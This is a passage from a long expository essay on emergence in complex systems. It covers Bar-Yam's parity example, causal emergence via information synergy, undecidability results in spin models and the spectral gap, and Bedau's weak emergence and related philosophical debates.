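V(3) = 6 × 1.918 − 2 × (4 × 2.585) + 3 × 2.585 ≈ −1.415

V(4) = 4 − 6 × 1.918 + 4 × 2.585 − 2.585 ≈ 0.245.

These add up to 4, as they should. Bar-Yam prints the rounded values 3, 3, −1 and 0, which add up to 5.

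The example has the negative value he was looking for but does not fit his definition of strong emergence, because someone who observes only pairs can work out the constraint. Two members move in the same direction a third of the time and in opposite directions two-thirds of the time. If each change is written as +1 or −1, the product of their changes therefore averages 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The square of the total change is the sum of four squares, each equal to 1, and twelve such products (each pair counted twice), so it averages 4 − 12/3 = 0. A square that averages zero must always be zero, so the total never changes.

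Bar-Yam says that this constraint, unlike parity, has counterparts in the subgroups, which he uses to explain why the oscillations are smaller for a budget with six members than for six bits with a parity rule. But the calculation works for any fixed total, including some of his other examples, such as the number of players on a team. Parity is much harder to detect because it leaves no trace in any smaller group.

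### Synergy

Partial information decomposition, developed later, describes the same effect more cleanly. It divides the information that several sources give about a target into three kinds. Redundant information comes from more than one source, unique information comes from only one, and synergy comes only from the sources taken together. In the parity example, a alone gives no information about c, and neither does b, but together they give one bit, all of it synergy. V(3) measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, so a system with plenty of both could have a V(3) of zero.

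Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, use synergy to define emergence over time. They consider features that can be computed from a system's full present state, such as its parity. They call a feature causally emergent if it helps to predict the system's future in a way that no single part does. (They also define stricter versions, in which no group of up to k parts does.) They prove that a system has a causally emergent feature if and only if its parts have synergy about its future.

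Two of their examples show different ways this can happen. In the first, the parity of a row of bits tends to stay the same from one step to the next, but the bits otherwise change at random. If parity stays the same 90% of the time, present parity gives about 0.53 bits of information about future parity, but the whole present state gives none about any individual future bit. They call this causal decoupling. In the second, the parity of the row sets the next value of the first bit, and coin flips set the rest. They call this downward causation, because a property of the whole determines a part.

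The definition is difficult to apply to large systems, because the number of terms in the full decomposition grows faster than exponentially with the number of parts. Rosas and colleagues therefore use a shortcut for a feature chosen in advance:

Ψ = (information the feature gives about its own future) − (sum of the information each part gives about that future).

A positive Ψ is enough to establish causal emergence. A negative one leaves the question open, because the sum counts redundant information again for every part that carries it. They tried the test on three systems:

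- In Conway's Game of Life, they made small patterns such as gliders collide on boards of 15 by 15 cells. The types of pattern present at the start gave 0.99 bits of information about the types left 1,000 steps later, and Ψ was 0.58.
- In a simulated flock of ten birds, Ψ was positive for the position of the flock's centre when the birds avoided each other moderately, but not when avoidance was very weak or very strong.
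- In recordings from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain, the feature was the position of the animal's wrist as a computer predicted it from the signals. Ψ was positive for predictions up to about 0.2 seconds ahead.

The claim is modest, as the result for Life shows. Single cells are poor predictors of what a collision will leave behind, which is unsurprising because Life's rule depends on a cell and its eight neighbours. Anyone who studies blocks of nine cells can find the rule and compute the collision from it. Rosas and colleagues say that their theory concerns prediction rather than explanation, and that it is unrelated to strong emergence in Chalmers's sense.

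They also point out that the result depends on what counts as a part. Suppose that two bits, a and b, tend to keep the same parity over time. The same system can be described by a and a new variable p that records whether a and b are equal, since a and p together give b. The parity is now one of the parts and predicts its own future value, so the emergence disappears even though the system has not changed. Rosas and colleagues suggest that synergy under every reasonable division into parts might be a stronger kind of emergence, and leave this for future work.

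*Greater than the parts* (2021) reviews this approach, and *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) revisits how to measure emergence in large systems. Researchers have also measured synergy among AI agents built on language models.

### A logic gate and the environment

Parity is a clear case of a property that nobody can infer by observing the parts, but it is easy to derive in other ways. An observer who sees the whole row can discover it quickly, because without a constraint the chance of ten consecutive observations all having odd totals would be 1 in 1,024, whether the row had three bits or 400. Even someone who does not know which of the N bits the rule covers can identify them from slightly more than N observations by solving a set of linear equations. The rule allows 2^399 states for a row of 400 bits, but the large number of states hardly makes the rule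 harder to discover.

Someone who knows how the system works may not need to observe it to find the parity rule. Two coin flips and a logic gate that outputs 1 when its inputs are equal produce exactly Bar-Yam's four states, with the right probabilities, and anyone with the circuit diagram can derive the rule in one line.

This seems to conflict with Bar-Yam's definition of a strongly emergent property as one not found in the parts "or in the interactions between the parts", because the gate is an interaction between the three bits. Bar-Yam means the interactions of conventional physics, which act between two particles at a time, and he contrasts them with constraints that cannot be broken down into pairs. But a gate is made of particles, and he accepts that pairwise interactions can make many particles depend on one another. If the gate is part of the system, the constraint follows from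 the parts and their interactions.

Bar-Yam answers that the constraint comes from the environment, which interacts with the system "to select the allowable states". This works for the three bits by themselves, because nothing about them determines which combinations will be allowed. But it makes the emergence depend on where one draws the system's boundary, since one can derive the constraint from a description of the bits and their environment together. Bar-Yam says something similar about his lock and key, whose relationship becomes an ordinary constraint once the system includes both.

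He also thinks the constraint shows up in how the system responds when the environment acts on it. An attempt to flip two bits succeeds because the total stays odd, and an attempt to flip one fails. Someone watching a single bit would see it flip on some occasions and not on others, depending on what was happening to the other bits. He takes this as evidence that the whole affects its parts. However, the ensemble alone does not determine these responses. The circuit with the gate has the same four states with the same probabilities, and therefore the same V(k), but flipping one of its inputs succeeds, and the output changes to match. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam say that their later formalism does not deal with causes or mechanisms.

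Intervening on a system can reveal constraints that can't be found by observing its parts. In *A topological approach to the problem of emergence in complex systems*, Pascual-García (2016) analyses three-bit systems with a logical method for building explanations out of observed properties. The method misses constraints that act on all the bits at once, so he proposes that the observer look for them by disturbing the system.

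He and Bar-Yam think natural selection is a likely source of such constraints. Bar-Yam expects to find them in living organisms more than in machines, which engineers usually design so that the behaviour of the whole follows from that of the parts. This is plausible, since selection acts on whole organisms, but Bar-Yam gives no worked biological example, and many effects of selection might be visible in single traits or pairs of traits. He offers his mathematics as a way to study this kind of strong emergence, which he does not regard as a limit on science.

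## The view that some large-scale properties cannot be computed at all

A property is undecidable if there is no general method for calculating it, even for someone who knows the rule for every part and has unlimited time and memory. Bar-Yam's parity rule, by contrast, is hard to discover by watching the parts but easy to work out from a circuit diagram. Physicists have proved that some ordinary large-scale properties, such as the magnetisation of a grid of spins, are undecidable in certain models. Some of these physicists have concluded that even a complete theory of the smallest parts might not be enough to explain how wholes behave.

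### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will halt on that input. If such a program, H, existed, someone could use it to write a second program, D. D takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If H reports that it halts, D loops forever, and if H reports that it doesn't, D halts. When D is run on its own text, it therefore halts only if H reported that it wouldn't, and loops forever only if H reported that it would halt. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

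If a program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it until it does. But if it is still running after a billion steps, an observer may not know whether it will halt later, and no single method can settle this for every program.

In 1953, H. G. Rice extended the result to almost any question about what a program does with its inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it doubles its input. Given any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P, throws away the result, and then doubles its own input. The new program doubles its input only if P halts, so a general test for doubling would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as its length, or about what happens in its first thousand steps.

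*Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024), a review published in *Physics Reports* in 2025, explains how physicists usually apply such results to matter. Physicists design a model of a physical system with a computer built into it, so that some physical property depends on what the computer does. A general method for calculating that property would then solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

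### A grid of spins that records a computation

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, did this for the Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets and now also use for gases, neural activity and flocking. The title refers to "More is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist P. W. Anderson argued that large systems can have properties that are difficult or impossible to deduce from their parts.

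The model is a grid of spins, each either 0 or 1 in this version, in which only neighbours interact. Its energy is

H = Σ c_xy s_x s_y + Σ M_x s_x,

where s_x is the spin at position x, c_xy is the strength of the interaction between neighbours x and y, and M_x is the external magnetic field at x. An arrangement with the lowest possible energy is called a ground state. In the version Gu and colleagues use, the grid is infinite and periodic, which means that one finite patch of interactions, repeated over and over, describes all of it. The exception is one edge, where an external field holds each spin at a chosen value.

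The first step is to make spins do logic. If two neighbouring spins a and b have energy a + b − 2ab, the energy is 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ, so in the ground state b is a copy of a. This works as a wire. A NAND gate has two inputs, a and b, and an output z that is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Three spins behave like this in their ground states if their energy is

3 − 2a − 2b − 3z + ab + 2az + 2bz.

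| Inputs | Energy if z = 0 | Energy if z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 3 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correct output always has energy 0 and the wrong one always has more. (Three spins on a square grid can't all be neighbours, so an actual block needs extra spins as wires.) Any logical function can be built from NAND gates, so each has a corresponding block of spins, with inputs along one side and outputs along the opposite side, whose ground states are the combinations with correct outputs. These all have the same energy, so none is energetically preferred until something fixes the block's inputs.

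Next, Gu and colleagues fit the blocks together to imitate a cellular automaton. The simplest kind is a single row of cells, where each cell's next state depends on its own present state and those of its two neighbours. Each present state must therefore reach three places in the layer below. One kind of block makes three copies of the state, another lets two wires cross, and another applies the automaton's rule. Each layer of blocks computes one time step, so distance from the fixed edge represents time, and the field along that edge sets the starting pattern. When every block is in one of its ground states, the whole grid is also in a ground state and records the automaton's complete history.

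Some automata of this kind can run any program. Rule 110, which has two states per cell, is the simplest known example. In such an automaton, the edge can encode any program and its input, and the rest of the grid records the run.

A physicist who measures only averages would learn little from this record, because most of the spins belong to wires and gates. Gu and colleagues therefore replace each copying block with a large "magnifier", which also makes the copies but has spins that are nearly all 1 if the cell is live and nearly all 0 if it is dead. They call the long-run share of live cells, averaged over all cells and all time steps, the automaton's prosperity, p. If 99% of the spins in the grid match their cell in this way, the proportion of all spins equal to 1, which is the magnetisation up to a constant, must lie between 0.99p and 0.99p + 0.01. That range is 0.198 to 0.208 for p =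 0.2, and 0.594 to 0.604 for p = 0.6.

Anyone who could calculate the magnetisation of every such grid could therefore estimate the prosperity of every automaton and starting pattern. Gu and colleagues argue that estimating prosperity in every case is impossible because it depends on what the encoded program computes. They support this step fairly informally, pointing out that in many automata different results produce different numbers of gliders, which can set off growth that never ends.

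Other magnifiers give similar results for other properties:

- **Correlations at a fixed distance** measure how often spins that far apart agree. A magnifier can have a different pattern of agreement for each input.
- **Correlation length** measures how quickly correlations fade with distance. Anyone who knew it could tell whether the automaton's live cells eventually all die out.
- **The partition function** is a sum over all states from which physicists calculate a system's thermodynamic properties. At zero temperature it depends on the number of ground states. If ten spins in a magnifier can point either way without changing the energy when the input is 1, each such input multiplies that number by 2^10 = 1,024.

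These results are for systems at absolute zero. Gu and colleagues expected them to extend to higher temperatures, even though heat would flip some of the spins and could corrupt the record. Sixteen years later, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues still listed as an open question which properties of such systems, if any, remain undecidable at finite temperature.

### The spectral gap

The fixed edge weakens this construction because it amounts to writing a program along the side of the material. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) avoids using one. The spectral gap is the energy difference between a quantum system's ground state and its next-lowest state. A system is "gapped" if it has a single ground state and this difference stays above some fixed amount however large the system grows. It is "gapless" if, in the limit of infinite size, a continuous range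 of energies begins at the ground state. Gapped systems have short-range correlations, and phase transitions occur where the gap closes.

For every whole number n, Cubitt and colleagues define a square grid of particles with the same interactions everywhere. They prove that the grid is gapped if a certain universal Turing machine halts on input n, and gapless if it doesn't. The construction has four main parts:

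1. The digits of n appear in an angle that forms part of the interactions, and a quantum algorithm called phase estimation reads them out.
2. Following an idea of Richard Feynman's, the ground state contains every step of the computation at once, in the form (1/√T) Σ |t⟩|ψ_t⟩, where |ψ_t⟩ is the state of the computer at step t and T is the number of steps. Reaching the halting state costs a little energy.
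3. One copy of the computation would add too little energy to matter in a large grid. The particles therefore also form a pattern that never repeats and that contains squares of every size in the series 4, 16, 64 and so on. A copy runs along one edge of each square. If the program halts, every square large enough for it to finish adds some energy, and the total grows without limit as the grid grows.
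4. Cubitt and colleagues combine all this with a system already known to be gapless and add one separate state of zero energy. If the program halts, the rising energy lifts everything else away from that state and leaves a gap of at least 1, in units of the strongest interaction. If it never halts, the gapless system's continuous range of energies stays at the bottom.

A grid like this can look gapless at every size anyone has simulated and then suddenly become gapped at a larger size. No algorithm can calculate that size in every case.

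Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial". Each particle has an enormous number of possible states, and they did not know whether the result would survive small changes to the interactions. Later work has removed some limitations. Bausch and colleagues extended the result to one-dimensional chains in 2020. *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2024) showed that it still holds when the interactions are unchanged by a quarter turn, as they are in many realistic models. This was not obvious, because the same symmetry makes some related tiling problems much easier. However, the particles in this model interact in groups of four, and their interactions change under mirror reflection.

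Other researchers have found undecidability in the boundaries between phases, in the long-run averages of quantum systems and in the flow of idealised fluids. However, Dong and colleagues showed in 2023 that a particular type of noise makes one undecidable family of problems about entangled particles decidable, though still extremely hard. It is unknown how many of the other results would survive realistic noise.

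### What undecidability rules out

An undecidability theorem shows that no single algorithm works for every system in an infinite family. Each system can still have its own algorithm that gives the correct answer. For example, the question of whether one particular grid's magnetisation is above one half is decidable, because one of two very short programs, "print yes" and "print no", answers it correctly. Turing's kind of undecidability therefore never applies to a single yes-or-no question about a single system, although this doesn't help anyone find out which program is right.

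A related result, which goes back to Kurt Gödel, does apply to single systems. Suppose mathematicians could prove, from some fixed set of axioms, whether each grid in the family is gapped or gapless. An algorithm could then find the right answer for any grid by listing all possible proofs until it reached the one for that grid. But Cubitt and colleagues have shown that no algorithm can do this for every grid, so there must be particular grids for which neither answer can be proved from those axioms.

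In 2015 they said that their methods could not pinpoint such a grid, but the later review, which all three co-wrote, explains how to do so in principle. A Turing machine can list everything that follows from the standard axioms of set theory and halt only if it reaches a contradiction such as 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever and a grid that encodes it is gapless, but nobody can prove either fact from those axioms. In 2016 Scott Aaronson and Adam Yedidia described a machine with only 7,910 states that nobody can prove, from the same axioms, will run forever.

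A grid that encodes the contradiction-seeking machine is about as close as the theorems come to a single whole that nobody can derive from its parts, but it is still some way from strong emergence. Anyone who believes that the axioms are consistent, as most mathematicians do, can conclude that the grid is gapless, and can prove it by adding consistency as an axiom. The grid is also fully determined, and the proofs depend on this. In the construction by Gu and colleagues, the first row and the automaton's rule fix the second row, the second fixes the third, and so on forever, apart from any spins deliberately left free. If the interactions left the automaton's cells undetermined, the grid could not record a computation and the theorem would not follow.

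Gu and colleagues put it more strongly, writing that someone could assign two different values to one of these properties and "there would exist no logical way to prove which assignment is correct". That holds for some grids and a given set of axioms, but many other grids of the same kind are easy to solve. They also say that any large-scale law for these quantities must be logically independent of the interactions. But a law that gave the magnetisation of every such grid from its description would itself be a general method of calculation, which they argue cannot exist. Their result therefore counts against simple large-scale laws as much as against derivations from the interactions, although it does not rule out laws that relate one measured quantity to another.

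The review takes a milder view, and Mile Gu and Álvaro Perales, who both worked on the 2008 paper, are among its authors. They and their colleagues say that undecidability belongs to the mathematical model and not to the physical system. Every undecidable problem contains an infinity somewhere, such as infinitely many particles, unlimited time or infinite precision. (To the objection that real systems are finite, the 2008 paper replies that physicists need infinite models to understand real materials.)

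The infinity need not come from a large number of parts. In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle bouncing between mirrors in a closed box can act as a universal computer, so almost any question about its long-term motion is undecidable. Quanta Magazine (2025) contrasts undecidability with chaos, in which a being with infinitely precise knowledge of the present could still predict the future. Undecidability would prevent even that being from predicting the future, and Broad's archangel too, if the archangel has to calculate by following an algorithm. An archangel who could complete infinitely many steps could still find the answer by following the computation through all of them.

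### From the halting problem to a digital universe

Murialdo and colleagues use the halting problem to argue for strong emergence in the universe itself. They assume that the universe is a deterministic Turing machine or a simulation running on one, that it can carry out only a finite number of steps in its lifetime, that only random information can enter from outside, and that it has no infinite computer to call on. In such a universe, they say, a question and its answer are a case of strong emergence if they meet six criteria:

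1. Both fit inside the universe.
2. The answer is objectively true and not random.
3. Nobody inside the universe can derive the answer from the bottom up.
4. Evidence that would support the answer can exist inside the universe.
5. Learning the answer can have physical effects.
6. Someone inside the universe can actually discover the answer and the evidence.

They ask whether a particular program halts. To meet the third criterion, they choose one that would run longer than the universe could simulate.

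For the fourth, they use MIP* = RE, a theorem that Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues announced in 2020. In it, a person with limited computing power tests several untrusted but much more powerful "provers" by asking them questions. The provers share entangled particles but cannot communicate with each other. If the program halts, they can pass the test, and if it doesn't, they will fail at least half the time. Murialdo and colleagues compare this to a blind woman who wants to know whether two marbles differ in colour. She shuffles them behind her back and asks a sighted man which is which. If he is only guessing, his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

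The fifth criterion is easy to meet, because an engineer could build a robot that moves one way if the provers pass the test and another way if they don't. Murialdo and colleagues call the answer "ethereal information" and say that it helps determine what the robot does, along with the robot's hardware and software.

They admit that they can't prove the sixth criterion, since the powerful provers in their example come from outside the universe, but they argue that it is plausible. Photons travel at the speed of light from the start, without accelerating to it, and perhaps an answer could also appear complete, without anyone deriving it. They also discuss Boltzmann brains, minds that random fluctuations might assemble.

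The argument starts from Turing's theorem but relies on infeasibility. The provers can show only that a program halts, not that it runs forever, so a long enough simulation would reach every answer they can confirm. Murialdo and colleagues accept this. They say that their version of strong emergence may include only states that logically follow from earlier ones, and that the universe's physical make-up probably entails the answer.

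The rest of the argument depends on the assumption that the universe is a digital computer, and they give little evidence for it. They cite physical limits on information and computation similar to Lloyd's, but those limits would apply equally to a finite universe that was not a computer. They also mention a claim that a maximum speed points towards digital physics, but relativity has a maximum speed and treats space and time as continuous. The test with the provers also needs truly random coin flips, which a deterministic machine cannot produce, so the randomness has to come from somewhere else.

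Even if the assumption is true, it works against the conclusion. In a universe that is a computer, everything that happens is a result of its computation. If a machine inside it printed the right answer with convincing evidence, the universe would have produced the printout by applying its basic rules to earlier states, within the steps available to it. That is what Murialdo and colleagues mean by deriving something from the bottom up, so anything that meets the sixth criterion fails the third. Random information offers a way round this, because a fluctuation might produce a device that gives the right answers. But on their own account, the earlier state and the random information together would still determine what the device does.

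The robot is not a counterexample either. The universe can move it by computing only the messages it receives and the result of a short check, without determining whether the program halts. Murialdo and colleagues imagine two universes that are identical except that the program halts in only one, so the same messages pass the check in one and fail in the other. But they concede that if the two universes were physically identical, the program would do the same thing in both.

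They start from the puzzle of how the universe can reach its next state without enough computing power to calculate it. This puzzle does not arise if the universe is not a computer. They think the argument could be extended to other forms of physicalism, but leave that for future work.

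## The view that everything follows from the parts, but only by simulation

Most questions about wholes are decidable. For example, a computer that has the position of every bird in a flock, and the way birds respond to their neighbours, can work out whether the flock will split in the next ten minutes by simulating each bird's movement step by step. Defenders of weak emergence think that everything about a flock, a cell or an economy follows from its parts in this way, and that wholes surprise people because nobody can work out what the whole will do without going through the steps in between.

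### Bedau's definition

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gave this view its standard form. He considers a system whose parts change state according to a rule, the "microdynamic". A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation". The external conditions are the starting state, whatever enters from outside later, and the outcome of any random event. Simulating the system means applying the microdynamic to all the parts repeatedly and looking at the result.

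Some systems can be predicted without simulation. In a cellular automaton that Bedau calls Spreading Life, a dead cell becomes live if any of its eight neighbours is live, and live cells never die. A single live cell grows into a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells after t steps, so after 1,000 steps there are 2,001² = 4,004,001 live cells. The grid has the same possible states as in Conway's Game of Life, but nobody knows a formula like this for most patterns in Life.

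One of these is the R pentomino, five live cells in a shape a little like the letter R. It spreads into an irregular mass that throws off gliders, and it isn't obvious whether the number of live cells will grow forever. People learned by running it that the growth stops. After 1,103 steps, only still and oscillating shapes remain in an area of 51 by 109 cells, apart from the gliders that have moved away.

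The definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Bedau imagines a supercalculator that works many orders of magnitude faster than any human. It would finish sooner but would still have to go through the steps, so he doesn't regard weak emergence as a human limitation. Weak emergence is hard to establish, because someone would have to show that no shortcut exists. Bedau admits that he knows of no such proof for the R pentomino and relies on empirical evidence instead. The evidence is mostly that nobody has found a shortcut, which does little more than suggest that none exists.

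He later allowed that this kind of emergence comes in degrees. In the central cases, simulation is the only way to derive the property, and it is feasible. In weaker cases, a shortcut exists but is useless in practice. In stronger cases, even the simulation is infeasible or would never end.

### A glider, and a computer made of gliders

In Life, a live cell needs two or three live neighbours to survive, and a dead cell needs exactly three to become live. Here is a glider over four steps, with O for a live cell:

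```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

In the first step, the top cell and the bottom-left cell each have only one live neighbour, so they die. The other three have two or three and survive. The dead cells at the left end of the second row and just below the middle of the third row each have exactly three live neighbours, so they become live. After three more steps, the original shape reappears one square down and one to the right.

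Anyone who has simulated a glider in the Game of Life once can predict its later positions without simulating it again. After four million steps on an otherwise empty grid, it will have moved a million squares along the diagonal. The usual example of weak emergence therefore barely satisfies Bedau's definition, and he accepts that someone who has examined such a pattern can derive its behaviour indefinitely far ahead. Prediction is harder when gliders collide with other patterns.

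Collisions also make it possible to build a computer. A stream of gliders can carry a signal, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. Some patterns, called glider guns, emit a new glider at regular intervals. If a gun fires across the path of a signal, timed so that colliding gliders destroy each other, the gun's gliders get through only where the signal has gaps. The outgoing stream is the signal with its 1s and 0s swapped, so the arrangement works as a NOT gate. Guns and "eaters", which destroy any glider that hits them, can also form AND and OR gates. Conway proved that a suitable arrangement of such gates is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

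This is the computer in Fromm's toy example of strong emergence. Bedau considers Life's phenomena weakly emergent at most, because the rule and the starting pattern determine everything that happens. The two readings are compatible. As Fromm says, the theory of computation would still hold if the lower level changed, and someone who knows the rule and the starting pattern can still find out what this particular computer will do by running it.

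### What mathematicians have proved about shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no calculation can determine its behaviour with essentially less work than the system itself does. Bedau equates this with weak emergence. He also compares it to algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. That comparison is loose, because a short program can produce even a very long history of the Game of Life. The program needs only the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps, though it takes a long time to run.

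The best-studied example is Rule 110, a one-dimensional cellular automaton that can run any program. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1 (Cook 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). To make Rule 110 imitate a Turing machine, Cook encodes the machine and its tape in a central pattern with a repeating pattern on each side.

Neary and Woods showed that this imitation avoids the exponential slowdown that researchers had first assumed. According to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), Rule 110 can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine in a number of steps that grows no faster than t³ log t. Because the imitation is this efficient, predicting Rule 110 is about as hard as any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. These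 problems form the class P, and the hardest of them are called P-complete.

P-completeness concerns how much using many processors can speed up a computation. Finding the state of one cell after 1,000 steps can be done by starting from the 2,001 cells that could affect it and applying the rule a million times. About 2,000 processors could compute each row in a single round and finish in 1,000 rounds. A problem belongs to the class NC if a polynomial number of processors can solve it in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the logarithm of its size. If the number of rounds were the square of the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, for example, 1,000 steps would take about 100 rounds and a million steps about 400. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains that predicting Rule 110 is in NC only if P = NC, which would mean that every problem in P is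 also in NC. Most computer scientists think that P and NC differ, but nobody has proved it.

A cell of Rule 110 can be computed without simulating every step in sequence. A block of 11 cells determines what its middle cell will be five steps later, and there are only 2^11 = 2,048 such blocks. Someone who has tabulated them all can jump five steps at a time and compute 1,000 steps in 200 rounds. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) is therefore wrong, taken literally, to conclude that each step must be simulated in sequence, "without shortcuts". P-completeness does not exclude much larger savings either. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* considers model fluids whose particles hop along a grid and collide. It shows that no parallel method can predict t steps in much less than √t rounds, unless another unproved assumption fails. That still allows for a method that predicts a million steps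 in about a thousand rounds.

The result is also about the hardest starting rows, and some rows are easy to predict. A row of zeros, for example, never changes. The result concerns the exact state of a cell, while *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* describes coarser versions of Rule 110 that follow their own rules. So there is good reason to believe that no general method predicts Rule 110 dramatically faster than running it, but this doesn't show that any particular pattern, such as the R pentomino in Life, has no shortcut.

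### Kim's exclusion argument

Some philosophers want higher levels to do more than this, and to have causal powers that the parts lack. The best-known argument against them comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Suppose that thirst makes someone reach for a glass. The thirst depends on a state of the brain, and that brain state is already enough to make the arm move. If the thirst is a separate cause, the movement has two causes, each sufficient without the other, as when two people throw rocks that hit a target at the same moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the five premises that produce this result:

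1. Emergent features depend on lower-level features, which necessitate them.
2. Emergent features are real.
3. They have effects.
4. They are distinct from the lower-level features they depend on.
5. Every lower-level physical effect has a purely lower-level physical cause.

Kim thinks it implausible that everything a mind does has two sufficient causes, so he rejects the fourth premise and identifies the thirst with the brain state. Strong emergentists commonly reject the fifth. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin points out that this is coherent, because the basic equations of physics take forces and energies as inputs, and a new force could be one of them. But he sees "not a scintilla of evidence" for such a force.

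Bedau avoids the problem by treating a large-scale cause as just the sum of many small ones. For example, one glider gun emits a glider every 46 steps, and a certain cell in the gliders' path is repeatedly live for four steps and then dead for 42. The gun causes this pattern, and so do the updates of the cells in between, but the gun's effect consists of those updates. So there is only one cause, which can be described in two ways. In each particular case, he therefore agrees with Kim that the higher-level cause is identical to the lower-level ones.

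The argument is a bigger problem for the state-counting view. Fromm accepts that the lower levels determine the whole, so his biological and cultural laws can't add any causes of their own. Davies can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the fifth premise, since he denies that a law constrains a system when nothing in the universe could compute the result.

### Would particles behave differently in a brain?

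The physicist Sean Carroll objects to strong emergence on more empirical grounds. In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, Carroll and Parola (2024) note that a brain consists of electrons, quarks, photons and other particles that quantum field theory describes very accurately. The theory predicts how any given state of these particles will change. If consciousness is strongly emergent, some of those predictions must be wrong when the particles are in a brain.

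They also work out what that failure could look like. The next state of a particle would be

(its own evolution) + (the effect of nearby particles) + σ × (a new effect),

where σ depends on the arrangement of the whole system. It would be zero in experiments with a few particles and could become nonzero in a brain. Physicists might have missed an effect like this because they usually test a few particles at a time. However, physics gives no reason to expect it, and any theory that included it would have to avoid instabilities and respect the conservation laws, at least within experimental limits. The argument therefore doesn't show that strong emergence is impossible, only that it is a large claim about how particles behave, with no experimental support.

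Carroll and Parola call a coarse theory emergent if it agrees with the detailed one over time. We can let the detailed state evolve and then coarse-grain the result, or coarse-grain first and then apply the coarse theory's own law. Both routes must lead to the same state, at least approximately. The Earth's orbit passes this test, because its centre of mass is enough to predict its path around the Sun. They then distinguish several types, whose numbers don't match those of Fromm or Bar-Yam:

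| Type | How the higher level relates to the lower | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | A coarse-graining that needs no division into parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| 1a, direct | Each large thing consists of particular small ones, and a simple formula connects them | The density and pressure of a fluid |
| 1b, incompressible | The same, but the connection has no short formula | Gliders |
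| 2, nonlocal | Large-scale things depend on widely scattered parts | Mental states, a treaty |
| 3, augmented | The higher level has new variables that the parts don't fix | Consciousness, on some theories |

Only Type 3 is strong emergence. In Type 2, σ could also be nonzero, but the extra effect would depend only on the states of the particles. Quantum field theory as we know it would then fail in brains, although the parts would still determine the whole. So finding that electrons behave strangely in a brain would not be enough to establish strong emergence.

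This classification looks for something different from Bedau's definition. A lone glider is a good case of emergence for Carroll and Parola, because someone who knows its position and direction can ignore the individual cells. It is a poor case for Bedau, for the same reason. (It is also an odd example of incompressibility, since a full list of gliders has only 16 patterns, four for each direction.)

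Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, adopts the same approach and describes emergence as an economy of description. One of his examples is temperature, which he writes as

T = (1/3)m⟨v²⟩ × (1 ± 1/√N)

for N particles of mass m and average squared speed ⟨v²⟩, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. With 100 particles the temperature is uncertain by 10%, and with 10^22 by one part in 10^11. Rizi also says that reduction alone cannot derive collective phenomena such as financial crashes. That sounds like strong emergence, but he holds that such systems obey physical laws and that the missing derivation is a "tractable" one, so his claim concerns feasibility.

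### Replies

In Carroll's argument, quantum field theory makes either right or wrong predictions for a large system. Davies would add a third possibility, that it makes no complete prediction for a large enough system, but this reply depends entirely on Landauer's premise.

Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions whether small things determine large ones in quantum field theory. Physicists use renormalisation to work out how quantities such as the strength of a force vary with the scale of measurement. Adlam argues that these calculations are reversible except at certain special points. If so, large and small scales are fairly symmetric in the mathematics, and we needn't regard the small as more basic. She presents this as a reason not to assume reductionism, rather than as a proof that it is false. Her argument concerns particle physics and doesn't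 rely on the number of states, so it offers little direct support for the claim that the behaviour of flocks or economies can't be derived from their parts.

In *The Demystification of Emergent Behavior*, Marsh (2009) argues that lower-level rules are necessary for higher-level ones but not sufficient. For example, quantum mechanics governs how carbon bonds with hydrogen, but it doesn't determine how many carbon atoms a chain has or whether it branches. This is true of the laws alone, but Bedau derives the whole from the laws together with the starting state and outside influences, and those include which atoms are where.

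A better reply is that explaining an outcome requires more than showing what determined it. Bedau gives the example of a transit strike that causes a traffic jam and makes everyone in an office late. Tracing the path of every car could explain this, but it would leave out the fact that everyone would still have been late if different cars had been on the road, because the strike had pushed traffic density above a critical level.

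He makes the same point with two streams of six gliders, one from a glider gun and the other from an irregular collection of cells that happens to emit six in a row. The cell-by-cell history fully accounts for the stream in both cases, but the further claim that many other arrangements of cells would have produced the same stream holds only for the gun.

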